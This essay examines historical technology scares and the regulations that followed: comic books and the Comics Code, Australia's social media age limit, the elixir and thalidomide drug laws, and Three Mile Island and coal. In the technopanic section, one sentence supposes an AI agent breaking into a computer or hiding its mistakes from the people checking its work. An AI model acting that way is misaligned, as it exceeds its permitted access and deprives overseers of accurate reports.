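Wertham published his book *Seduction of the Innocent* in the spring of 1954. That April and June, a Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held three days of hearings in New York. Wertham told the senators that Hitler was "a beginner compared to the comic-book industry". He thought Superman taught children to enjoy seeing people punished. Another psychiatrist, Lauretta Bender, testified that she had made Superman capes with her young patients and that the worst result was a few bumps. Most other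 experts disagreed with Wertham, as Hastings notes, but newspapers across the country were linking comics to burglary, torture, murder and the theft of a plane.

The horror-comic publisher William Gaines did the most damage to his own side. Senator Estes Kefauver showed him a cover with a bloody ax and a woman's severed head and asked whether it was in good taste. Gaines said it was, for a horror comic, and his answer made the front page of the *New York Times*.

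The subcommittee reported in March 1955 that the country should not take the "calculated risk" of selling crime and horror comics to children, but it rejected government censorship. By then publishers had formed a new trade association and, in October 1954, adopted the Comics Code. Its 41 rules banned vampires, werewolves and the word "horror" in titles. They also went well beyond crime and horror. Comics could not joke about divorce or show police officers and judges in a way that encouraged disrespect, and they had to use good grammar "wherever possible". By late December the Code's administrator, a former magistrate, had demanded changes to 5,656 drawings. He said a quarter of the changes were to play down women's curves.

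The Code was voluntary, but most wholesalers refused to handle comics without its seal of approval. Gaines held out at first, then gave in, and quit the association in October 1955. He gave up comic books and turned *Mad* into a magazine, a format the Code did not cover. The number of comic book titles fell from 650 in 1954 to 300 in 1955, according to one fan historian's chronicle, *Newsstand Period 1922*. A Crisis of Innocence's *Comics Graveyard* cites Hajdu's list of 896 artists, writers and others who never worked in comics again. The Code does not explain all of these losses, because publishers were also having trouble with distribution and losing readers to television.

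Publishers relaxed the Code in 1971, and it weakened further as specialist shops began buying from distributors that carried comics without its seal. Marvel left the Code in 2001. DC and Archie, the last two publishers to use the seal, dropped it in 2011.

### Wertham's altered evidence

Wertham's papers at the Library of Congress opened to researchers in 2010, almost thirty years after his death. Tilley searched them for letters from librarians and found that Wertham's case notes often did not match his book.

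Wertham's most useful informant was a 15-year-old gang member called Carlisle. In the book, Carlisle's remarks appear to come from at least four different boys. Wertham also left out Carlisle's comment that he had learned about robbery from the movies. A 13-year-old called Dorothy regularly skipped school, which Wertham blamed on crime comics and the jungle heroine Sheena. He did not mention that she was a runaway, belonged to a gang and had a reading disability, or that she was a colleague's patient whom he had never met.

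Wertham linked *Batman* to the case of a 13-year-old boy who had sexually abused another boy. According to the notes, the 13-year-old preferred *Superman* and war comics to *Batman*, and the other boy had previously assaulted him. Wertham also exaggerated how many children he had seen. Gizmodo's *How one man's lies almost destroyed the comics industry* reports that he told the Senate he had examined 500 young people a year, but that, according to the records, his Harlem clinic admitted only about 500 people under 17 in ten years.

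Nyberg thinks it unfair to dismiss Wertham as a failed social scientist. In her view, his case rested on a serious tradition of psychiatry that looked for the social causes of behavior, and the popular articles replaced that reasoning with anecdotes. This is a fair defense of his general approach, but it does not excuse changing what patients said. By leaving out details such as gangs and abuse, he also hid some of the social causes he was supposed to be looking for.

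### Judging the comic book scare

There is little evidence that comics caused juvenile crime. Some were unsuitable for a seven-year-old, and a parent could reasonably object to drawings of severed heads without believing that they led children to commit crimes. But the country was alarmed by the claim about crime, and Wertham never had good evidence for it.

The concern was therefore far out of proportion to any demonstrated harm. Hajdu argues that there was not even a startling increase in delinquency, which one senator called "the fifth horseman of doom". The public could not have known that Wertham had altered his evidence, but senators had heard from experts who disagreed with him, and anyone could have asked how many law-abiding children read comics.

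The reaction was also misdirected, because removing horror comics from newsstands did nothing about the poverty, violence and abuse that Wertham's patients had experienced.

The rules lasted for 57 years, much longer than the fear. They made comics tamer, but nobody has shown that they reduced delinquency. An industry that fears regulation can impose stricter rules on itself than a legislature could. The comics rules were private, which is probably part of why they lasted. No legislature had to renew them, no court had to decide whether they violated free speech, and wholesalers enforced them at no cost to the government.

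### Orben's cycle

Comics were one of many media to cause such alarm. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and she compared them to alcoholics. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben observes that many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play.

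Orben divides the process into four stages. First, people worry about a new technology, often because they connect it with a trend that already troubles them, such as youth crime or depression. Second, politicians take up the cause, which makes them look tough on companies and protective of children, and they ask scientists for answers. Third, scientists start studying the technology almost from scratch. Fourth, the research moves too slowly to guide policy, a newer technology draws public attention, and the cycle starts again.

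Research starts over with each new medium because the field has no shared theory for applying findings from one medium to the next. Scientists usually begin by asking whether the new medium harms children in general. After some years they find that the answer depends on the child's age and circumstances and on what the child is watching or reading. They may also find that the influence runs both ways, since unhappiness may lead a child to watch more television. But these findings are about television, so when video games arrive, researchers go back to asking whether games harm children in general.

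Orben sees more promise in studying the activities a technology makes possible. For example, research on what happens when strangers can send children private messages might apply to games consoles, social networks and whatever replaces them.

Better research might still come too late. Orben draws on David Collingridge, who pointed out in 1980 that a technology's harms are hard to see while it is still new and easy to control. By the time they are obvious, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Orben concludes that governments will always have to act on incomplete evidence, though she considers it too extreme to restrict a technology until its makers prove it harmless.

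Orben's cycle is a theory of why we fail to find out whether new technologies are harmful. In its last stage, people move on without getting a good answer, so the cycle gives us no reason to assume that the fears were false.

### The technopanic argument

Other writers draw a more reassuring conclusion from the same history. The policy analyst Adam Thierer has long argued that "technopanics" lead governments to restrict useful technologies because of inflated or hypothetical threats. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes a similar case. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, which Grady and Castro wrote for a center affiliated with the foundation, applies it to AI systems that produce text, images and music.

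Grady and Castro describe a "tech panic cycle" in which fear starts low, rises as activists, politicians and journalists spread alarming claims, and falls as people get used to the technology. Their examples are printed books, recorded sound and films. Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed novels for suicides and murders. In the 1920s people blamed jazz records for delinquency, and one physician connected the jazz age with tooth decay. The public eventually embraced all three technologies, so Grady and Castro expect the fear of generative AI to fade as well. They want lawmakers to hold off on rules aimed directly at generative AI until then.

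The history gives us some reason to doubt certain claims about AI. Newspapers that say a chatbot is ruining a whole generation once said the same about novels. But there are several problems with using this history to make forecasts about AI in general.

People can stop fearing something that is still dangerous. Orben quotes a 1935 list of inventions that had frightened parents, which includes the automobile along with films, the telephone and cheap paperbacks. Parents got used to cars, but road crashes are still one of the leading causes of death among young people worldwide. Fear may also fade because somebody deals with the problem. In Grady and Castro's own account, the American musicians' union banned its members from making recordings in 1942 and ended the ban in return for royalties, so the musicians' worry about losing income did not simply turn out to be silly.

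The choice of examples is a bigger problem. Books, records and films make good examples because the fears about them faded, so this list has the same selection problem and hindsight bias as other lists of past panics. A fairer list would also include asbestos and leaded gasoline, if they alarmed people at the time.

The examples are also nearly all about media effects, the effects of words, sounds and pictures on their audience. Some worries about AI are of this kind, including many about children and chatbots, but the failures that alignment researchers fear are mostly different. A horror comic could at worst give a reader bad ideas, while an AI agent can break into a computer or hide its mistakes from the people checking its work. Even a long record of false alarms about media is therefore very weak evidence about how likely those failures are.

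Finally, the theory is hard to test. Grady and Castro wrote in 2023, when they thought the panic was still rising, and in 2026 most Americans still thought that AI was developing too fast. Grady and Castro never said when the fear should fade, so this does not refute them, but a lawmaker who took their advice could also wait indefinitely.

### Social media and Australia's age limit

Social media is harder to judge than comics because we do not yet know how it will turn out. Those who think it harms teenagers point out that teenagers' mental health has declined as social media use has grown. They can also point to direct evidence of bad experiences. The editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026) cites an Australian government study which found that 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media. About 70% of these users had seen harmful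 content, and more than half had experienced cyberbullying. Unlike comic books, social media also lets strangers contact children, and about 14% of these users had experienced grooming behavior, in which someone builds a child's trust in order to abuse them.

But most studies have found only a weak link between social media and poor mental health. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that even reviews of reviews found only small associations. Two trends can also coincide without one causing the other, and depression may lead teenagers to spend more time online.

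Social media could seriously harm a few people even if its average effect is small. If it made 20 pupils in a school of 1,000 severely ill and left the rest unaffected, the average change would be tiny. Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026), in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, conclude that screen time is a poor guide to risk. The child's vulnerability and the kind of content seem to matter more. The evidence therefore doesn't show that social media is harmless or that it is ruining a generation.

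Australia restricted children's use of social media without waiting for a clearer answer. Since December 10, 2025, platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to about A$50 million. The regulator, eSafety, announced in *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) that companies had removed access to those accounts in the first half of December.

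The results from surveys of children are less impressive. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* is the first report from a study of more than 4,000 children and their parents. Among children aged 10 to 15, the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52% before the law to 42% three months after it took effect. The share using at least one such platform fell only from 86% to 81%, since children can watch many videos without an account or borrow someone else's. Sport, time with friends and family, and signs of problematic internet use hardly changed, while messaging and online gaming increased. Among parents of children who used social media, the share who did not know about it rose from about one in four before the law to one in three afterwards. The regulator does not know why, but a law that leaves children online and their parents less aware could make some children less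 safe.

A smaller study from the University of Newcastle, in Australia, followed 408 adolescents and found much the same. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. The two studies differ on how much children relied on workarounds. The Newcastle researchers found clear evidence of fake and borrowed accounts, while the regulator found that few of the children who kept their accounts had used workarounds. About half of the children who kept their accounts said the platform had never checked their age.

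These results show that the law has not yet kept many children off social media, so we cannot use them to judge whether doing so would improve children's mental health. More findings from the regulator's study are due through 2027 and 2028. Britain, France, Spain and several other countries are already moving toward similar laws, as we would expect from Orben's account of slow research and impatient politicians.

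The Australian government has defended the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Teenagers break drinking laws too, and a law can do some good without stopping everyone. But a drinking age depends on shops asking for identification, and many of the platforms' youngest users say nobody has asked them for any.

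## Thalidomide and the law on new medicines

Twice in the twentieth century, a drug disaster led Congress to rewrite the law on medicines. The harm was real and severe both times, unlike the harm that Wertham blamed on comic books, so the main question is whether the laws addressed what had gone wrong. After the first disaster, in 1937, manufacturers had to show that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. After the second, over the sedative thalidomide, they also had to show that a new drug worked. Thalidomide did work, though, and the problem was the terrible birth defects it caused.

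### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was an effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely for some time as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and smell, but nobody checked whether it was poisonous. More than 100 people in 15 states died after taking it, many of them children with sore throats.

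Massengill had broken almost no law. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not require companies to test new drugs for safety, and it was legal to sell a toxic one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because it was mislabeled. The word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it.

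Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search. One woman in East St. Louis told an inspector that she had destroyed her bottle, but he found it unbroken in the alley where she had thrown it, with enough left to kill a child. The searchers got back all but about six of the 240 gallons. The firm's owner said he did not feel "that there was any responsibility on our part", and Watkins killed himself.

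### The 1938 law

Congress had been considering a stricter drug law since June 1933. Drug makers opposed it, newspapers feared losing advertising, and apple growers objected to limits on poisonous spray residues. One of the bill's drafters, the law professor David Cavers, recalls in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the public hardly knew it existed. The *New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the bill became law, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it.

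Cavers also thought the elixir might have killed people even if Congress had passed any of the earlier versions. Those versions would have let the FDA seize a dangerous drug only after it had gone on sale. After the deaths, Senator Royal Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman introduced bills to make companies show that a drug was safe before selling it. Congress added Chapman's version to the main bill, which President Roosevelt signed in June 1938.

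The new section directly addressed the cause of the deaths. The elixir killed people because nobody had tested the solvent, and a few simple animal experiments would have revealed the danger. The FDA's *Part II*, from the agency's history of drug law, credits the public outcry with reshaping the drug rules and pushing the bill through Congress. If Cavers is right about how little people knew of the bill, the public helped pass a good law without understanding it, by supplying the pressure while officials and a few legislators worked out the remedy.

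### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in the 1950s. It seemed much safer than other sedatives because an overdose did little harm, and some women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell it in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had joined the FDA about a month earlier.

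Under the 1938 law, Merrell could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. FDA historian John Swann explains in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that Kelsey found the evidence closer to testimonials than to proper clinical research. She returned the application as incomplete, and her superior supported her when Merrell complained. In early 1961 she read in a British medical journal that the drug could damage patients' nerves. During the Second World War she had studied how drugs pass from mother to fetus, so she asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy.

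Late that year a German pediatrician and an Australian gynecologist independently linked the drug to a rare defect in which a baby's hands or feet grow directly from the shoulders or hips. Grünenthal withdrew it in Germany in November 1961. Swann puts the worldwide toll at 8,000 to 10,000 birth defects, plus an unknown number of stillbirths. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* reports more than 10,000 children in 46 countries.

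Kelsey had not discovered the birth defects. But if she had let the application through, Merrell could have been selling thalidomide from late 1960, about a year before the drug was withdrawn in Germany. The rule Congress wrote after the elixir deaths gave her the power to block the application.

Thalidomide still harmed some Americans. Merrell had given the drug to doctors as an experimental treatment, which the law allowed with little supervision. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, more than 1,200 doctors received over 2.5 million tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of these patients were pregnant, though Swann says more than 600. Seventeen American babies were born with the defects, about ten because of Merrell's trials and the rest because their parents had brought the drug from abroad.

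When Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide, Merrell told the FDA but wrote to only 37 of the American doctors, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* *Time* ran a clear report in February 1962 that included the American brand name, and the *New York Times* ran another on page 37 in April, but few people seem to have noticed. On July 15, the *Washington Post* put a story by Morton Mintz on its front page, with a photograph of Kelsey and a headline calling her a "heroine". Newspapers across the country picked it up, and President Kennedy gave her a medal in August.

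Sherri Chessen, a children's television presenter in Arizona, had become pregnant in May and was taking tablets that her husband had brought back from England. She read about thalidomide in her local paper the day after the *Post* story, and her doctor confirmed that the tablets were thalidomide. She told a newspaper her story to warn other mothers, lost her job, and had to travel to Sweden for an abortion.

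It is hard to call this alarm disproportionate, because pregnant women could still find the tablets in their medicine cabinets. Some people probably overestimated their own danger in August, since the drug was not on sale in the United States and Merrell had withdrawn its application in March. The larger error was the lack of concern during the previous eight months, when a front-page warning could have protected more pregnant women.

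### How a bill on prices became a law on effectiveness

The *Post* story came from the staff of Senator Estes Kefauver, who had questioned William Gaines about horror comics in 1954. Kefauver had started hearings on prescription drug prices in 1959. His subcommittee found that the arthritis drug prednisolone cost 1.6 cents a tablet to make and sold for almost 30 cents. He wanted to increase competition among drug companies, partly by changing the patent laws.

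Other complaints came up at the hearings. One former drug company executive criticized misleading advertisements, then added that some of the products did not work. Officials from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which then included the FDA, suggested requiring proof of effectiveness. In the National Library of Medicine's oral history *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974), Ellenbogen, the lawyer who drafted the department's bills, says the department had been considering the idea well before Kefauver proposed a law. Kefauver included the requirement in his 1961 bill, alongside his measures on prices.

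The drug industry and the American Medical Association opposed the bill, and by early 1962 it was in trouble. Kefauver's staff saw that thalidomide could revive it. Both houses of Congress passed a revised version unanimously, and Kennedy signed it in October, less than three months after the *Post* story. Time's *Medicine*, a report published the following week, attributed the law to shock and "panic" rather than to Kefauver's long investigation. It also said few doctors or patients could work out what Congress had enacted.

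Most of the measures on prices had disappeared. The most important new rule required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Such a rule would not have kept out thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, an essay from the libertarian Cato Institute, therefore argues that the law had almost nothing to do with the tragedy that got it passed.

This criticism is partly right, but other parts of the law did address what had gone wrong. Companies now had to give the FDA results from animal tests before trying a drug on people, and patients had to consent to take part in a trial. The FDA also gained more control over such trials, through which most of the American victims had been exposed to thalidomide. The law ended the rule that a drug was approved automatically after 60 days, so a company could no longer win approval just because a reviewer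 was slow or distracted.

Even these changes might not have revealed thalidomide's danger. The new animal tests were to include pregnant animals, but according to *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, the drug does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals. The paper calls the 1938 and 1962 rules on animal testing "crisis-driven regulatory panic". This seems unfair to the 1938 rule, since animal tests would have shown at once that the elixir was poisonous.

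Effectiveness and safety also overlap more than the criticism implies. Before 1938 a company sold an extract of horsetail weed, called Banbar, as a treatment for diabetes. The weed was harmless, but Cavers points out that a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die as surely as if it were poison. A rule requiring proof that drugs work would have protected such patients, but not the mothers who took thalidomide.

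### Policy windows

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed a theory that helps explain why a safety scare produced a rule about effectiveness. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe its three "streams" of activity. The problem stream contains the troubles people are paying attention to, the policy stream contains the remedies specialists have already worked out, and the political stream includes the public mood and who holds office. Occasionally the three come together in a "policy window", a brief chance to get something passed.

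A good remedy can take years to draft, but public attention may last only a few months, so advocates prepare their proposals in advance. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon's description of them as "waiting for problems to float by to which they can attach their solutions". Kefauver fits this description closely, except that he also helped draw public attention to the problem by leaking the story.

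*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars commonly explain new regulation as a response to a tragedy, in which a dramatic event rouses the public and the outcry makes politicians act. This account can explain why Congress passed a drug law in 1962 rather than in 1961, but not why the law required proof of effectiveness. To explain that requirement, we have to look at the bills that were already available.

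Not every proposal that is ready when a policy window opens becomes law, however. Kefauver's measures on prices were as ready as the rule on effectiveness, but they failed. This was probably because a test of whether drugs work was easier to present as protection for patients, while changes to patents threatened the profits of an industry that could still lobby. A remedy can also be written after a crisis begins, as the most important section of the 1938 law was. Copeland and Chapman could add it after the elixir began killing people because they had a larger bill to attach it to, the cause of the deaths was simple, and they had several months.

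The bills that are already drafted can therefore matter as much as what the public understands. Suppose an alarmed public wants action on a dangerous product, and the only bill available restricts its advertising. Legislators may pass that bill and tell voters they have acted, even if the danger lies in how the product is made. If a good safety bill were available, the same alarm could save lives. An AI disaster might likewise help pass whichever AI bills were ready, whether or not they dealt with its cause.

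### Peltzman's criticism

The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on the market. Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024) describes how government contractors spent the 1960s checking whether drugs approved since 1938 worked. For new drugs, the FDA came to expect randomized controlled trials, which randomly assign patients to get the drug or something else. Swann calls these trials the gold standard that regulators still rely on.

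The best-known criticism came from the economist Sam Peltzman in 1973. According to the Cato essay, he found that 61% fewer new drugs were approved after 1962 than he would have expected without the law. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, says he also concluded that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the share of new drugs that did not work. He put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. He also concluded that the law had reduced competition and so raised prices by $50 million a year, the opposite of what Kefauver wanted.

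Peltzman had identified a real weakness in how people judge regulators. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year and its approval takes two years longer than necessary, 2,000 people die who could have been saved. Nobody can identify them, so newspapers can't print their photographs. A regulator who approves another thalidomide will be notorious, so officials have a strong reason to delay. A public that notices only the harm from bad drugs will tend to demand too much caution.

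His estimate is less certain than the general point. It depends on a projection of how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and the number may have fallen for other reasons. Chemists may have already made the easier discoveries, and thalidomide could have made companies and doctors more cautious even without new rules. It was also hard to tell how many of the earlier drugs worked, because companies had not needed to run trials to show it.

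Peltzman made his comparison about a decade after the law, so it cannot support the Cato essay's suggestion that we may still have about 60% fewer good new drugs. The essay also reports that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug rose from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion in the 2000s and early 2010s. The 1962 law is unlikely to be the only reason for a fourteenfold rise so long afterwards.

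The essay proposes dropping the requirement to prove effectiveness and letting doctors and patients find out what works. But it concedes that when a patient takes a drug and gets better, we don't know whether the drug was responsible. That is the main reason for running controlled trials. Most people recover from a sore throat, so a doctor who gave 100 patients a useless syrup would see most of them improve.

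Both laws have lasted, but the 1938 rule has the clearer record of success, since it kept thalidomide off the American market. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . Medicines regulation*, points out that diethylene glycol, the poison in the elixir disaster, has continued to poison patients elsewhere, even though many countries now have similar systems. The 1962 law made evidence about new drugs much better, though economists still argue over the time and money this takes. It did not solve Kefauver's original problem, the price of medicines. Fifty years later, Greene and Podolsky (2012), in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals*, observed that many of the issues Congress had cut from his bill were still obstacles to affordable medicines.

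## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant near Middletown, Pennsylvania. Unlike the elixir and thalidomide, the accident caused no detectable physical illness. But it changed how American companies ran their reactors and hardened public opposition to building more. It makes sense to judge these results separately, because the changes in operation made reactors safer, while the opposition favored coal, which kills far more people than nuclear power.

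### The accident

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms, and water carries the heat away. The core still needs cooling after the reactor shuts down, because its radioactive material keeps giving off heat.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, describes the accident in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. At about 4 a.m. the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. Pressure rose in the pipes around the core. A relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped as steam. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed, but its light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

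No instrument measured how much water covered the core, so the operators relied on the water level in a connected tank. Because that level was high, they thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. They also turned off the pumps that moved water through the core, because low pressure had made the pumps shake. The core overheated and about half of it melted, but the steel vessel and the concrete building around it kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

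The roughly two million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem of radiation, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray and as much as they would normally get from natural sources in three or four days. Even somebody standing at the edge of the site throughout the accident would have received less than 100 millirem, about a year's natural dose.

Nobody nearby knew this at the time. Two days after the accident began, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and more than 100,000 people left the area. Reports then spread that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode and blow off the lid. That fear came from a mistaken calculation within the NRC. The reactor contained too little oxygen for an explosion.

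### The Kemeny Commission

President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, led by the mathematician John Kemeny. It reported in October 1979 that equipment failures had started the accident and the operators' mistakes had made it serious. But it put much of the blame on the people who had trained the operators, written their confusing procedures and designed a control room in which more than 100 alarms went off within minutes.

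Managers and regulators had also missed a warning. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency water. There was no damage because the reactor was running at low power and the operators noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wanted to warn other plants, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. The commission thought the industry and the NRC had become too confident that nuclear plants were safe.

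The commission concluded that the most serious health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress, especially among people living nearby and families with small children. This stress was a real harm, and some of it came from false reports. But residents had reason to worry, because the experts were contradicting one another, and a mother who took her children away on the Friday was following official advice.

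### New training and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The industry reforms closely followed the commission's diagnosis. KUNC's *Lessons Learned From Three Mile Island's Meltdown* (2011) reports that every plant must now have a replica of its control room where operators can practice for emergencies. The NRC required better instruments and valves and expanded a program that stations inspectors permanently at each plant. Companies must tell the agency immediately about significant events and rehearse their emergency plans several times a year.

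The companies also set up their own watchdog in 1979, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs or builds a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it ever since. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) explains that the companies recognized one company's actions affected all the others. INPO sends teams, including staff from rival companies, to inspect each plant and score it against standards that are often stricter than the law. If a company ignores the findings, INPO can take the matter to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. A suspended company would have trouble getting insurance, although INPO had never needed to suspend one.

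The comic book publishers had also regulated themselves under public pressure, but their rules had little to do with delinquency. INPO dealt with problems in training and management that had contributed to the accident. Its reports are confidential, which probably makes companies more candid but prevents the public from checking the results.

The available figures show a large improvement. In the early 1980s a typical plant shut down automatically six times a year, but by 2007 most plants went a whole year without an automatic shutdown. Workers' collective radiation dose fell by a factor of seven. Plants' output rose from 63% to more than 91% of what they could have generated by running constantly at full power. The NRC found that safety systems were needed about a tenth as often in 2007 as in 1985.

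The government laboratory PNNL attributes the higher output partly to INPO and partly to modified equipment and better maintenance. Companies also had a financial reason to improve, because a plant earns nothing while it is shut down. But a plant can run smoothly while a dangerous fault develops. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, where the valve stuck in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO regards the discovery as a defining moment that showed what can happen when managers neglect safety.

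### The collapse in reactor orders

Orders for new reactors were already falling before the accident at Three Mile Island, which people often say ended the growth of American nuclear power. They fell from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. By the end of September 1974, companies had postponed 70 reactors they had already ordered, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

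The energy researchers Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, calculate that American companies made about 40% of all their reactor cancellations before 1979. They think weaker demand for electricity was among the most important causes. Demand had been growing by about 7% a year, a rate at which it doubles in ten years. After the oil crises of the 1970s, growth fell to about 3%, and at that rate doubling takes more than 23 years. A company that had ordered a reactor to meet the demand it expected in 1985 might not need it until well into the 1990s. By 1975 the industry's spare capacity was 35% of peak demand, above its usual target of 15% to 20%.

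Interest rates then rose to about 20% around 1980, which badly hurt projects that took a decade to build and earned nothing until they were finished. Some companies had also begun construction with as little as a tenth of the design complete. Costs rose in France, Germany and Britain too, without an accident like Three Mile Island.

This evidence shows that the accident did not start the decline, but public fear may still have mattered, because opposition to nuclear power had also begun before 1979. Time reports that safety and environmental concerns helped lengthen the average construction time from seven years in 1970 to about twelve a decade later. Some of that delay was probably worthwhile, given the Kemeny Commission's findings.

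Poberejsky and Gex (2024) put much more weight on the accident. They argue that it halted the growth of American nuclear power, and that replacing fossil fuels with reactors could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. They start from the old goal of 1,000 American reactors by 2000. Companies had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1978, so the country would probably have fallen far short of it even without the accident. The accident may well have ended projects that would otherwise have survived, but nobody has a reliable count of them.

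### The social amplification of risk

The accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation but had large effects. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) propose a way to explain such cases. They compare society to a stereo receiver that strengthens some signals and weakens others. Scientists, reporters, officials, campaigners and friends each select and interpret the information they pass on about a danger.

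Four features of information about a danger can increase alarm. A large volume of stories, even accurate ones, keeps people's attention on the danger. Disputes among experts make people doubt that anyone understands the problem. Dramatic reports, like the one about the hydrogen bubble, are easy to remember. Words and images can carry associations, as when nuclear energy makes people think of mushroom clouds.

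People then decide what the event means, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash may kill many people without causing much public alarm, because people know roughly how trains fail, but a small reactor accident can suggest that the people in charge do not understand the machine and that worse accidents will follow.

Taking such a signal seriously can be rational. Suppose engineers say that a core will melt once in every 20,000 years of reactor operation, and one melts after the country's reactors have run for a combined 500 years. If the engineers were right, the chance of a meltdown that early was about 2.5%. The accident would be a good reason to doubt their estimate even if it hurt nobody.

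The public response to Three Mile Island first hurt the company that owned the plant. The rest of the industry then faced stricter rules and more opposition, and other complex technologies may also have come under suspicion. A public response can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the original problem. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese in the 1980s, French producers were pleased at first, but then worldwide sales of the cheese fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it.

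A response can even increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and startup are the riskiest stages of operation. Society can also play down a danger. Kasperson and colleagues give radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples.

The theory is better at describing how alarm spreads than at predicting which events will cause it, and its inventors called it a "fledgling conceptual framework". They also deny that there is a "true" risk that society distorts. Lost trust and ruined businesses are real consequences, as they say, but we still need a separate estimate of the physical harm to tell whether a danger has attracted too much attention or too little.

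### Coal and Germany's phase-out

The best such estimate for electricity counts deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour produced. Canary Media's *Which power sources are most deadly?* gives figures from the research group Our World in Data of nearly 25 deaths for coal, more than 18 for oil and nearly 3 for gas. The rate for nuclear power is about 0.03, which includes deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, according to Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026). A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. At these rates, it would kill about one person every four years, and producing the same power from coal would kill about 200 people a year.

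The numbers are uncertain. The rates for fossil fuels come from a 2007 paper, and newer coal plants with good filters are cleaner. Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll range from hundreds to tens of thousands. But the world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even 60,000 deaths would add only 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, well below the rate for gas.

Germany closed its reactors before its coal plants. It had planned since the early 2000s to give up nuclear power, but in 2010 the government extended the reactors' lives. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government reversed that decision, shut eight of the country's 17 reactors and set dates for closing the rest.

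The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on power plants to estimate how much electricity each plant would have produced if the German reactors had stayed open. They found that coal replaced much of the lost nuclear power. In January 2020 they estimated that this caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. They put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion from air pollution, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. In a revised version published in 2022, they put the total at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths caused by pollution.

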